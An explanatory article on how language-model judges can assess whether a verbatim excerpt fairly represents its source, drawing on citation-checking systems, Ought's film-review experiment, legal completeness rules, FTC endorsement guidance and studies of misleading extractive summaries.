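# Language-model judges of whether an excerpt fairly represents its source

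## Background: excerpts, sources and model judges

An excerpt is a passage copied word for word from a longer document, the source, and shown without the rest. Excerpts are usually meant to support a claim, as when a lawyer quotes a line of a ruling or a search assistant prints a snippet under its answer. Software can easily check whether the quoted words occur in the source, but judging whether they represent it fairly is harder. Roughly, an excerpt is fair if its reader ends up with about the same view of the claim as someone who read the whole source. An accurate quotation can be unfair because another passage in the source may weaken, limit or reverse what the quoted words suggest.

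Editors and reviewers have traditionally checked whether an excerpt fairly represents its source by reading the source. Language models now write cited answers faster than anyone can read the cited documents, so developers use other language models, which researchers call judges, to do the checking. Most existing judges answer a related question, whether a given piece of evidence supports a given claim, and much of what is known about how well models might judge excerpts comes from that work.

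### An invented trial

In an invented example, investigators randomly assign 1,000 patients to a new treatment and 1,000 to usual care, and find no effect on deaths, with 120 in each group. They then look at the 180 patients under 50, 90 from each group. Six died in the treatment group and ten in the usual-care group, so deaths were 40% lower with the treatment. The trial report labels this subgroup analysis exploratory, meaning that it can suggest a question for a later trial but cannot settle one. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of four deaths among 180 people. Because total deaths were equal, four more patients aged 50 and over must have died in the treatment group than in the usual-care group.

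Someone now quotes a sentence from the report, "Among patients under 50, deaths were 40% lower in the treatment group", to support the claim that the treatment saves lives. The sentence is in the report and it is true. A reader who sees only this excerpt will probably think that the treatment works, at least in younger people. Someone who reads the whole report will also see the main result and the word "exploratory", which the excerpt leaves out, and will conclude that the trial gave no good reason to believe this.

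Real citations go wrong in the same way. *SemanticCite* (2025), which describes a system for checking scholarly citations against full papers, lists omitting critical qualifications and citing results selectively among the usual errors. It adds that abstracts rarely include the details a checker needs, such as limits on the population and a paper's acknowledged limitations. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examines answers from language models that search the web, and describes claims that appear in the cited source but are repeated without a critical qualifier. Earlier benchmarks offered only two labels, supported or not, and such a claim fits neither well, so the study scores each citing sentence on a five-level scale. These sentences are in the model's own words, not verbatim excerpts.

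### Checkers that receive only the snippet

Few readers correct a wrong impression by opening the source. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. When a results page carried one of Google's AI-generated summaries, users clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. In nearly all of these visits, then, users did not check the summary against its cited sources through its links, though click counts do not measure how many people came away with a wrong idea.

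The checking steps inside a question-answering system often have the same problem. Commonly, a retrieval step searches a collection of documents and returns some passages. A language model then writes an answer from those passages and attaches a snippet or a page reference to each statement. Finally, another model or a human reviewer receives a statement with its snippet and decides whether the snippet supports it. If retrieval returned only the subgroup paragraph of the invented trial, the later steps don't have the main result, and even a careful final check can't recover it.

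*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system in which a 280-billion-parameter model was trained to answer questions and back each answer with one quotation from a web page. Constraining the model's output could ensure that the quotation matched the page exactly. Paid raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. Their instructions defined support as enough evidence to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best versions met both conditions for 80% of a filtered set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations.

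The raters judged the quotation and the page's title, without the page. Menick and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict the raters' preferences, and used its scores to steer the first model. They withheld the full document from the reward model too, so that it would have the same material as a human user. The reward model therefore had no basis for scoring a fair quotation above a one-sided one that read equally well. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that verified quotes can still be cherry-picked, and gave the example of a study that looks convincing until one learns that several others failed to replicate it. The missing evidence in that example is in other documents, whereas in the invented trial it is a few pages away in the same document, so a checker could find it without any further search.

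As a remedy, they suggested adding an opposing agent to quote evidence against the claim. The research organisation Ought (2020) had already tried something close to this with people. Experts read a whole film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with quotations, in some versions through intermediate subclaims. Another expert added rebuttal quotations. Judges who never saw the review then rated individual steps of the argument. Under one reasonable setting of the scoring rule, 9 of the 49 arguments passed even though their claims were false.

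Some of these failures had a form that Ought wrote down in probabilities. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the full text. For many claims,

P(S | q) > 0.6, yet P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A quotation alone can make a claim more likely than not even when the full text all but rules it out. One false claim held that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations mentioned "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which the reviewer meant for immature adults. Remarks scattered through the review made that clear, such as one that a character is a college graduate, but no short rebuttal quotation could include them all. Allowing an opponent to respond only with quotations therefore does not always solve the problem. Ambiguous or figurative quotations contributed to three of the nine failures, and in eight the judges overlooked that some key evidence was missing. The experiment was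 small, and its results varied considerably with the scoring settings.

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a pipeline loses when its later steps cannot see the original problem. The study ran 21 open-weight models on mathematics problems split into several steps. In one condition, each step after the first received only the previous step's output; in the other, it also received the original problem. The model with the largest loss, gemma-3-12B, solved 15.0% of one problem set in the first condition and 55.5% in the second, compared with 79.5% in a single call. Where a single call clearly beat the restricted pipeline, restoring the problem recovered a median 63% of the difference. Adding text of similar length that contained almost none of the problem's words recovered nothing. The loss also depended on what a step passed on. It averaged 15.2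 points when a step reduced the problem to its quantities and the question, and 3.9 points when it also kept the relationships or restated the problem.

An excerpt is also a condensed handover, but the figures don't apply to excerpts. Many sentences make sense on their own, while a mathematics problem usually can't be solved if one quantity is missing. The placebo is the useful part of the result because it shows that restoring the missing content, rather than lengthening the prompt, caused the recovery.

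Several recent citation checkers deliberately restrict the evidence they use. *AtomCite* (2026), a pipeline for checking page references in long documents, retrieves up to two pages on either side of the cited page, but uses them only to propose corrections and must base its verdict on the cited page alone. One prompt in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which deals with legal citations, tells the model to verify that the specific page supports the specific proposition and to ignore whether the case as a whole concerns the right topic. The grading prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims with verbatim quotations, tells the model to check first whether the quotation itself states the point. This check will catch a writer who turns a quoted "may consider" into "should", but not one who omits a hedge that appears on another page.

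These designs suit their purpose, which is to check whether a reference points to the right words. A checker that sees the whole case might excuse a wrong page because the case is generally relevant. Limiting the checker to the cited page makes it stricter about location, but also hides any qualifying passage elsewhere in the case.

### Dedicated inference models and long-context judges

A dedicated inference model takes a pair of texts and returns a score. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a well-known family of these models, the largest with 770 million parameters. Each takes one document and one claim, and a score above 0.5 counts as "supported". Its developers trained the largest on about 35,000 labelled pairs, including 14,000 synthetic pairs whose documents averaged fewer than 200 words. Small models are appealing because they make it practical to run many checks. By the paper's count, a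 machine-written biography of 110 to 150 words can require between 130 and 205 separate checks.

When a claim comes with several documents, MiniCheck keeps the highest score, so the claim passes if any one document supports it. This rule is sensible for finding evidence, since most documents don't address most claims. But if a developer splits the invented trial report into paragraphs and applies the same rule, a misleading claim can pass. A strict model may reject "the treatment saves lives" because the subgroup paragraph covers only younger patients. The narrower claim "the treatment lowers deaths in patients under 50" will score high on that paragraph, so it will pass even though it scores low on the paragraph with the main result.

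Models of this type are still used. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that a group can run on its own computers. Its judge is MiniCheck, which checks each claim against the passages retrieved for that turn. The developers chose it because a hosted model would require sending queries and answers off-site. They first tested it on 120 responses in which people had marked the unsupported parts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.95 for question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 for the other two kinds of text.

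*Faithful by Design* (2026) studied a setting close to the invented example. It scored machine-written summaries of clinical trials with an entailment model, which estimates whether a statement must be true if the trial record is. Medically plausible claims received normal scores even when the record neither supported nor contradicted them. Those claims were made up, whereas an unfair excerpt misleads through what it selects from its source, but in both cases a checker has no contradiction to detect.

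A long-context judge is a general language model that receives an instruction, the whole source, the excerpt and usually the claim, and writes a verdict. The user can choose what question to ask. For the trial, the instruction might be to find any passage that would change the mind of someone who had read only the quoted sentence. A dedicated inference model can answer only the question it was trained on.

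However, the source has to fit in the model's context window, the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can take in at once. GopherCite's tokens averaged roughly four characters of English, so the 4,096-token window used in its training held some 16,000 characters, or 3,000 words. Many trial reports are longer than that. When a web page exceeded its share of the window, Menick and colleagues kept only a region around the search engine's snippet, so even the model that chose the quotation had sometimes received only part of the source. Many later models have windows large enough for an entire report, and long-context judging depends on them.

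A large model with a large context window acts as a long-context judge only when it is given the whole source. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a much cheaper commercial checker that returns only a label and a probability. Both judged 495 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. Astra's input averaged 843 tokens, so it was judging claims against short pieces of evidence, as a dedicated inference model does.

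### Misses and false alarms

Suppose that a judge examines 1,000 excerpts, of which 50 are unfair, and flags the ones it finds unfair. The figures are again invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair excerpts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Fair excerpts | 50 | 900 | 950 |

Recall is the share of unfair excerpts that the judge flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 40 of 90, or 44%. The other 50 flags are false alarms, which affect about 5% of all fair excerpts. For each one, somebody has to open the source and finds nothing wrong. The ten misses are a different and worse problem, because the judge has approved misleading excerpts.

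The judge in the table is right 94% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time. Because accuracy can mislead in this way, researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfair excerpts flagged and the share of fair excerpts passed. The judge in the table scores 87% on that measure, and the one that never flags anything scores 50%. Precision depends on how common unfair excerpts are. If half of the 1,000 excerpts were unfair, precision would rise from 44% to 94% with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms. A test set to which researchers have added many unfair excerpts can therefore make a judge look far more trustworthy than it will be in daily use.

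Systems with similar balanced accuracy can still differ in how many unsupported claims they pass. Do Rosario and Atef found balanced accuracy of 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, a gap well within the noise. But Jev passed 46 of the 198 unsupported claims (23.2%), while Astra passed 28 (14.1%). For someone who wants to screen out unsupported claims, that difference matters much more than the similar balanced accuracy.

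Papers also differ in which outcome they call positive. In Ought's experiment, a positive was an accepted claim, so a "false positive" was a false claim that the procedure accepted. For a judge that flags unfair excerpts, the corresponding error is a false negative, an unfair excerpt that the judge fails to flag. Ought wanted high precision above all, so that few accepted claims would be false. To avoid the same kind of error, the designer of an excerpt judge would want high recall.

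## What it means for an excerpt to represent its source fairly

We have to decide which excerpts are unfair before we can count how many a judge misses. By the rough definition, an excerpt is fair if someone who reads it would reach about the same view of a given claim as someone who reads the whole source. This doesn't specify how far apart the two views may be or who the readers are. Ought's film-review experiment is a good basis for working out these details because it compared these two kinds of reader.

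### An experiment with film reviews

Ought wanted to learn whether people who each see a small part of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. Ought employees served as the experts, and they counted a claim as clearly true or clearly false if they were at least 90% sure. For each claim, they built arguments of three sizes, which they called claim trees. The smallest had only the claim, the middle one added quotations for and against it, and the largest also had subclaims. For each step, judges rated how likely the conclusion was, from 0% to 100%.

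At least four judges rated each step. The researchers combined the ratings by comparing a chosen percentile of them with a threshold. For example, if the ratings were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, and the step would fail a threshold of 50%. They rejected a claim if any of its steps failed. The experts built trees for 51 reviews. The analysis covers the 49 reviews in which every step had enough ratings, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The judges gave 2,722 ratings in total.

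In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted.

| What the judges rated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 8% |
| Claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 36% |
| Claim with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 42% |

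The counts in the last row add up to 49 and those in the other rows to 51. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. Their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 correctly. Their perfect precision is based on two accepted claims.

All of these figures are biased upward, because Ought picked the percentile and threshold for each row after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall that kept precision above 80%. Under two other settings, the precision of the largest trees was 60%. Only eleven claims passed in each of the lower two rows, so passing one more false claim would have cut precision from 82% to 75% in one and from 91% to 83% in the other. The researchers wrote that the results did not show whether the larger trees worked better than the middle-sized ones. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation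 of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the work on the forum LessWrong, where Wei Dai commented that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later update.

The individual errors are more useful for defining fairness. The nine false claims passed at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. For each error, Ought listed every cause that had contributed substantially, so the counts overlap. Besides missing evidence that judges overlooked and ambiguous quotations, the causes included an overly complex step (eight errors), a claim that was not clearly false (three), and poorly chosen rebuttal quotations (two).

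One argument concluded that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, and judges didn't notice that these failed to establish the conclusion. The reviewer was actually excited that the film's artistic treatment of history was spreading. The expert who wrote the rebuttal could not point this out, because rebuttals had to consist of quotations and no sentence in the review stated the flaw.

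Ought also reported that "many claims" rested on a quotation that was convincing on its own but that the rest of the review explained away. Ought based this remark on reading the trees, and only three of the nine errors involved such ambiguous quotations. Each of the three had at least one other listed cause, and in two the claim was not clearly false. The experiment therefore illustrates well how a quotation can mislead, but provides very little evidence of how often this happens.

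### The weight of the omitted text

Under Ought's condition for a misleading quotation, the claim's probability falls from above 0.6 to below 0.1 once the reader has the full text. Odds make it easier to see how much the omitted text must contribute. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5

0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11

The odds have to fall from at least 1.5 to at most 0.11, a factor of 13.5. Bayes' rule says where this factor comes from. With S, q and t again standing for the claim, the quotation and the full text,

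odds of S given q and t = odds of S given q × P(t | S, q) / P(t | not S, q).

The final ratio must be below 1/13.5, which means the rest of the review must be more than 13.5 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. This is strong evidence, and it comes entirely from text that the reader of the quotation never sees.

Rebuttal quotations in the experiment were limited to 200 characters. Ought found that about 300 would sometimes have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, so a quotation could include only 4% of it. Suppose a review contains four independent details, each of which halves the odds that the claim is true. If the odds start at 1.5 (a probability of 60%), the four details together reduce them to about 0.09 (9%), while a judge who sees only one detail ends up at 0.75 (43%). The details must be independent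 because two mentions of the same fact should count only once.

Menick and colleagues noted that supporting quotations have a similar limit, because some facts follow from a body of text even though no short quotation supports them. Ought suggested letting rebuttals contain explanations as well as quotations, but had not tried it.

### The activists and the quiz option

Ought does not name the film in its example of the "high-school activists", but the quotations closely match Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's review of *The East* (2013) on Roger Ebert's website. The film follows an agent who infiltrates an anarchist group. Vishnevetsky complains that it relies on "conservative clichés about activism", such as the idea that activists are "all just rich kids angry at their parents", and that it turns into a movie about "slumming brats".

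A reader who sees only the phrases about kids and brats could easily picture teenagers. The full review describes a team medic, an expert hacker and a plot against a pharmaceutical company, and near the end it calls the medic a "Stanford-trained former aid worker". That phrase fits easily into 200 characters and would probably lower a judge's confidence a good deal, so a rebuttal may be less hopeless here than Ought suggests. But it settles the age of only one of the six members the review names. A rebuttal would need only four words from another review of the same film, in Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, which opens by recalling angsty high-school teenagers with wealthy parents and begins its next sentence with "They're all grown up".

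Whether an excerpt is fair depends on the claim it is supposed to support. The phrase about rich kids is fair as evidence that Vishnevetsky found the film's treatment of activism shallow. It is unfair as evidence that the characters are at school. It is also unfair as evidence that Vishnevetsky thinks activists are spoiled, since he calls that idea a cliché, though quoting the few words just before the phrase would correct this impression.

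Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, give an example in which the excerpt and the claim are the same words. They had GPT-4 answer questions with word-for-word quotations from web pages. When asked what kind of right the right to property is under India's constitution, the model quoted "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". On the web page, this sentence is one of two statements in a quiz that asks which are correct.

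A reader of the answer might give the statement a probability of 95%, or odds of 19. The quiz question by itself supplies no answer. If its four possible answers (one statement, the other, both or neither) are equally likely, someone who reads the question should give the statement 50%, or odds of 1. The odds fall by a factor of 19, more than Ought's condition requires, but the example does not meet the condition because 50% is well above 10%. The quiz gives no reason to believe or doubt the statement. The excerpt is still unfair by the broader definition, since the two readers end up with very different views. It would be fair if an answer key elsewhere on the page confirmed the statement.

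Such cases were rare in the study. Raters found that three of the 1,383 citations in answers built from quotations failed to support the answer, and all three had been quoted out of context. But GPT-4 was answering ordinary questions from snippets of about 1,000 characters, and nobody was trying to argue for a conclusion. The rate could be quite different for a lawyer's brief or a campaign leaflet.

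### Verbatim accuracy

Worledge and colleagues required a quoted answer to copy its source word for word and not to misrepresent the context. US advertising guidance also treats exact wording and fair representation as separate requirements. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), an advertiser may paraphrase an endorser unless the advertisement presents the words as exact, for instance by using quotation marks. The advertiser may not distort the endorser's opinion by taking it out of context, even in an exact quotation.

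Most research on misleading quotations in the news has concerned altered wording. In *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) studied what they call contextomized quotes. These are headline quotations that differ in meaning from the original statement, so they match no quotation in the article. In one Korean article, a financial expert said, "If we do not maintain our fiscal health, we may end up like Greece." The headline dropped his condition and quoted him as warning that a debt crisis like Greece's was on the horizon.

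Song and colleagues took a random sample of 2,000 articles and excluded those whose body text repeated the headline quotation exactly, because simple string matching can find these. Trained journalism students labelled the remaining 1,600 and found 814 with contextomized quotes and 786 with quotes that were reworded but kept their meaning. The researchers' detector compares the headline quotation with the most similar quotation in the article. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77.

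Their selection excludes the kind of excerpt that concerns a judge of fair representation. A headline that read "we may end up like Greece" would drop the expert's condition, but a string match would approve it because it copies his words, at least in the English translation. Even a quotation that keeps its meaning can be unfair as evidence for some claims. One headline that the students labelled as faithful quoted advice to avoid unnecessary gatherings altogether. The speaker had introduced this advice by saying that the point was not to prohibit or permit particular activities. The headline is fair evidence that he recommended staying home, but it would mislead as evidence that he announced a ban.

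### Truth and intent

An excerpt can fairly represent a source that is wrong, in which case it passes the mistake on. An excerpt can also misrepresent its source and still be true, as the statement in the quiz may well be. The Federal Trade Commission gives the example of a film producer who quotes a critic's review in an advertisement. If the excerpt from the review does not "fairly reflect its substance", the advertisement is deceptive because it distorts the critic's opinion, whether or not the film is good.

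The guides also require an advertiser who quotes an expert or a celebrity to have good reason to believe that the person still holds the view. A quotation could represent a review from five years ago fairly and still misrepresent what the reviewer thinks today. A judge that receives only the review cannot detect this.

Intent matters for blame, but it does not change what a reader believes after reading an excerpt. In another example from the Federal Trade Commission, a dermatologist promotes an acne treatment as "clinically proven" after reading an apparently sound study. The manufacturer has withheld a larger and better controlled study that found no significant benefit. The claim is deceptive and the manufacturer is liable for it, but the dermatologist, who had no reason to know about the withheld study, is not. Although the missing evidence in this example is in a separate document, the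 same distinction applies to excerpts, because a careless quotation can mislead as badly as a deliberately misleading one. Separating intent from effect also makes it easier to build a judge, since the text of a source can show what an excerpt leaves out but rarely why.

### Omission

Every excerpt leaves out most of its source, so judging whether one is fair means deciding which omissions matter. Courts have faced this question for centuries, because lawyers regularly present juries with part of a statement. New York's Field Code of 1850 let the other side inquire into the whole statement on the same subject. According to Capra and Richter (2020), in *Evidentiary Irony and the Incomplete Rule of Completeness*, modern federal courts require the missing part only if the excerpt creates a distorted impression of what the statement meant and the missing part is necessary to correct it.

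Capra and Richter illustrate this with a murder trial. A police officer testifies that the defendant admitted buying the murder weapon, but omits that the defendant also said he had sold it months before the killing. A reasonable juror would assume the defendant had admitted that he owned the gun when the murder took place. In a 2019 case, by contrast, a federal appeals court let prosecutors present a defendant's confession to owning a firearm without his earlier denial. It held that leaving out the denial did not change the meaning of the confession.

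The court's reasoning fits the definition if the claim is that the man confessed, because a juror who hears both statements will still believe that he did. If the claim were that he had told a consistent story, the confession alone would be badly misleading. A California case from 1960, which Capra and Richter also describe, has the same structure. A driver told a police officer that he had entered a junction on a red light, and explained that his brakes had failed. The explanation matters a great deal to whether he drove carelessly, though not to whether the light was red. The court allowed the defence to introduce the explanation.

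When Capra and Richter wrote, the federal rule covered only written or recorded statements, and some courts used the ban on hearsay to keep out the missing part. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 removed both obstacles. Under the current wording, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Evid. 106*, a party can require the introduction of any other part of a statement "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". Pennsylvania's rule still covers only written or recorded statements and does not mention hearsay, according to a comment in Pennsylvania Courts' *Remainder of or Related Writings or Recorded Statements* (2025).

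The federal wording leaves "fairness" for the trial judge to interpret and gives no measure of how much distortion is too much. It is more specific about timing. The original drafters' notes, which appear in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), give the "inadequacy of repair work" later in a trial as one of two reasons for the rule. The same concern applies to a search assistant that shows a one-sided snippet and puts the correction behind a link that hardly anyone opens.

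### Choosing a reader and a threshold

Readers also take different things from the same words. Ought's judges often disagreed widely about a single step even though they all had the same few quotations. A trial statistician would discount the subgroup result in the invented trial at once, while a patient might not. Fairness is therefore relative to a reader as well as to a claim, but it isn't arbitrary, because one can specify the reader.

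Legal standards routinely specify whose understanding counts. Capra and Richter refer to a reasonable juror. The Federal Trade Commission asks whether ordinary consumers would notice and understand a disclosure, and if an advertisement targets a particular group, it judges from that group's perspective. In its example of an app that supposedly halts cognitive decline, the relevant readers are older people, including those with impaired sight, hearing or cognition. The designer of an excerpt judge could similarly specify that the reader is a patient with no training in statistics.

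The comparison should be between readers of the same kind, one who sees only the excerpt and one who sees the whole source. Otherwise a difference in background knowledge could look like a defect of the excerpt. The readers also must not know the answer beforehand, because someone who is already certain about the claim will believe the same thing after reading either one, and every excerpt would count as fair. Ought guarded against this by having judges rate the claims on their own, and found that the judges had no strong prior opinions.

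The remaining question is how large a difference between the two views is acceptable. The cases below are invented, though the third uses the probabilities assumed for the quiz option.

| Belief after the excerpt | Belief after the whole source | Odds fall by a factor of | Meets Ought's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 8% | 21 | Yes |
| 90% | 40% | 13.5 | No |
| 95% | 50% | 19 | No |
| 99% | 90% | 11 | No |

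A reader whose belief in the claim falls from 90% to 40% has gone from confidence to mild doubt, and most people would call the excerpt misleading. The condition does not cover this case because the whole source leaves the claim fairly plausible. The omitted text changes the odds by the same factor as in the calculation with 0.6 and 0.1, but this reader started out more convinced. A fixed limit on the change in odds would also be flawed, because it would ignore the stakes. A fall from 99% to 90% is a large change in odds, yet the reader still believes the claim. Nobody would mind this for a claim about a film, but if the claim is that a bridge is safe, the chance of being wrong has risen from 1% to 10%, which matters a great deal.

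Ought's condition is also limited to excerpts that make a false claim look true. An excerpt can make a well-supported claim look doubtful too, as when someone quotes only the paragraph of caveats from a report with strong results. The general definition covers both cases.

A strict condition such as Ought's picks out cases that few people would dispute, so it suits a first test set. A checker in daily use would need a lower threshold to catch the falls from 90% to 40%, and would send more borderline excerpts to human reviewers. Its designer should choose the reader and the threshold before collecting labels, because changing either afterwards changes which excerpts count as unfair, and so changes the judge's measured recall even if the judge stays the same.

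## Why entailment is not enough: emphasis and implicature

Most existing checkers test for entailment instead of comparing the views of two readers. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people label the faithfulness of summaries, includes a typical prompt for a model judge. The judge receives a source document and one summary sentence. It should accept the sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and reject it when in doubt.

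This is a strict standard for a paraphrase, but a verbatim excerpt seems to meet it automatically. The argument has three premises:

1. The excerpt copies its words from the source.
2. The source asserts the words that the excerpt copies.
3. The source entails whatever it asserts.

If all three are true, the source entails every excerpt taken from it, so every excerpt passes. Among the 1,000 invented excerpts used earlier to explain recall, the test would miss all 50 unfair ones. This could happen with the judge prompt in *FineSurE* (2024), a method for evaluating summaries. The prompt requires the model to find the exact quote in the source that confirms each summary sentence. If the summary sentence is itself an excerpt, the model can return the same sentence.

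The first premise is true by definition and the third is hard to dispute, but the second is sometimes false.

### Words that the source does not assert

Documents contain many statements that their authors don't assert, such as reports of what other people said, hypothetical cases and views set out in order to be rejected. The quiz option about India's right to property was one example, since readers of the web page had to decide whether the statement was correct. The invented trial report might include the sentence "If a larger trial confirmed the subgroup result, the treatment would save lives." The report would not entail the last five words, even though someone could copy them exactly.

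Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) give a real example in *Extractive is not Faithful*. A CNN article about newborn sisters in Houston said that early news reports had called them the first all-female quintuplets born in the United States. It then said that a user had alerted CNN to clippings about quintuplet girls born in San Antonio in 1959. A summarisation system copied only the words "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". Zhang and colleagues point out that the summary lost the words "born in the U.S." Losing "early news reports said" seems at least as bad, because the summary then presents as fact a claim that the article goes on to correct.

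*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), which has several models debate whether a summary is faithful, also describes these kinds of error. It lists ways a summary can be hard to classify, including presenting a hypothetical as a fact, removing important qualifications and reordering information so that its significance seems to change.

Such errors are uncommon in the paraphrased answers that some checkers are designed for. Worledge and colleagues examined 28 faulty citations in answers from Google Gemini and classed only one as a claim taken out of context. Most of the others pointed to passages that merely shared keywords with the answer. But in answers built from quotations, lost context was the only fault of this kind they found.

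An entailment judge could catch most of these cases if it received enough of the source to identify who was speaking and under what condition. The subgroup sentence is harder because the trial report does assert it. All three premises hold, so the excerpt passes even though it misleads its reader.

### Summaries made of copied text

Zhang and colleagues studied how often copied text misleads. They collected summaries of 100 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from 16 systems, 1,600 summaries in all. The systems were extractive, meaning they copied sentences or clauses from the article, and the summaries kept these in their original order. Four annotators with training in language processing, two of whom co-wrote the paper, spent about three months labelling errors, with two annotators labelling each summary.

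| Error | What goes wrong | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "he" or "that" refers to something different in the summary | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete coreference | The reader can't tell what such a word refers to | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or a clause attaches to the wrong statement | 18 (1.1%) |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or a clause lacks the statement it needs | 171 (10.7%) |
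| Other misleading information | The summary gives a wrong impression in some other way | 79 (4.9%) |

At least one of these errors appeared in 484 summaries, or 30.3%. The researchers classify only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse as errors that stop the source from entailing the summary. Even if no summary had both, a perfect entailment test would reject at most 81 of the 484 faulty summaries and pass at least 83% of them.

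One failure of entailment comes from an article about an Indian army expedition to remove rubbish from Mount Everest. A system joined the copied words "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit.

In an article about a steak-eating contest in Texas, Molly Schuyler, who weighs 124 pounds, eats three 72-ounce steaks in 20 minutes and easily beats teams of football players and professional wrestlers. A summary copied three sentences from the article, which describe the huge competitors on one side, say that the contest "wasn't even close" and mention more than 13 pounds of steak. It left out Schuyler, so a reader will naturally conclude that the big men won. Two annotators labelled the summary misleading.

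The 4.9% figure counts only summaries that both annotators called misleading. At least one annotator called 149 summaries (9.3%) misleading. The annotators resolved their disagreements about coreference and discourse through discussion, but they could continue to disagree about what was misleading because Zhang and colleagues considered that judgement more subjective. The annotators also used the "misleading" label only for problems that fitted none of the other four types, so the quintuplets summary counts as incomplete discourse. The 4.9% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many summaries would mislead a reader.

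The 30.3% does not apply to single excerpts either. Many of the errors arise where a system joins two pieces of text, and one continuous passage has no joins. The rate also varied greatly with how the text was selected. Summaries that took the first three sentences of an article averaged 0.05 error types each. The highest average was 1.04, for a system that picked clauses to match a human-written summary as closely as possible. A single excerpt can still begin with "but" or "he" and leave the reader guessing what came before, and it can mislead in the way the steak summary did.

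### ExtEval and the older metrics

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether automatic metrics could find the errors. ROUGE counts word sequences shared with a human-written summary. FactCC is a small entailment model, and DAE applies a similar test to the grammatical links between pairs of words. QuestEval generates questions from the two texts and compares the answers, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in each. The table below shows how each metric correlates with the annotators' labels, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. A positive figure means the metric gave faulty summaries worse scores.

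| Metric | Correlation with the misleading label | Correlation with total error types |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| FactCC | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| DAE | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| QuestEval | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| ExtEval | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| ExtEval's sentiment part alone | 0.14 | 0.13 |

FactCC had the three premises built into its training. Its developers used sentences copied from the source as examples of faithful text and altered copies as unfaithful ones. It gave the summaries from the system that produced the steak summary an average score of 1.00, where 1 means fully faithful.

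ExtEval is the researchers' own metric, which they designed for extractive summaries. It adds up four scores:

- The incorrect-coreference score uses a separate model to group the words in each text that refer to the same thing. It is 1 if the same word belongs to different groups in the article and the summary.
- The incomplete-coreference score is 1 if the summary introduces someone or something with a pronoun or a phrase such as "the man", although the article had an earlier mention.
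- The discourse score is 1 if a sentence contains a linking term such as "but" or "however" and its neighbour is missing, or if a clause appears without the part of the sentence before it.
- The sentiment score is the difference between the average sentiment of the summary's sentences and that of the article's sentences. It can fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

The mechanical parts of ExtEval worked fairly well. Its discourse score correlated with incomplete discourse at 0.61, and its incomplete-coreference score correlated with incomplete coreference at 0.48. When ExtEval flagged incorrect coreference, it was right in 28 of 32 cases, but it found fewer than half of such errors.

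ExtEval was nevertheless almost useless for identifying misleading summaries. It could still correlate highly with total errors because only 79 of the 578 error labels were for misleading information. The sentiment score did best on that label, but its correlation of 0.14 means that it explained only about 2% of the variation. DAE looks better when its scores are averaged for each of the 16 systems, with a correlation of 0.64 between those averages and the misleading label. However, the averages all lay between 0.00 and 0.02, and an editor can't use a ranking of systems to find which summary to fix.

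These metrics all predate today's long-context judges, and nobody seems to have published a test of a newer model on the 1,600 summaries. The low correlations therefore show that the older methods missed misleading selection, but not how well a current model would do.

### Measuring emphasis

The steak summary changes the article's emphasis, the relative weight a text gives its parts through space, order and wording. The winner gets the most attention in the article, but the summary leaves her out. If software could measure emphasis, it might detect unfair excerpts without working out what readers believe.

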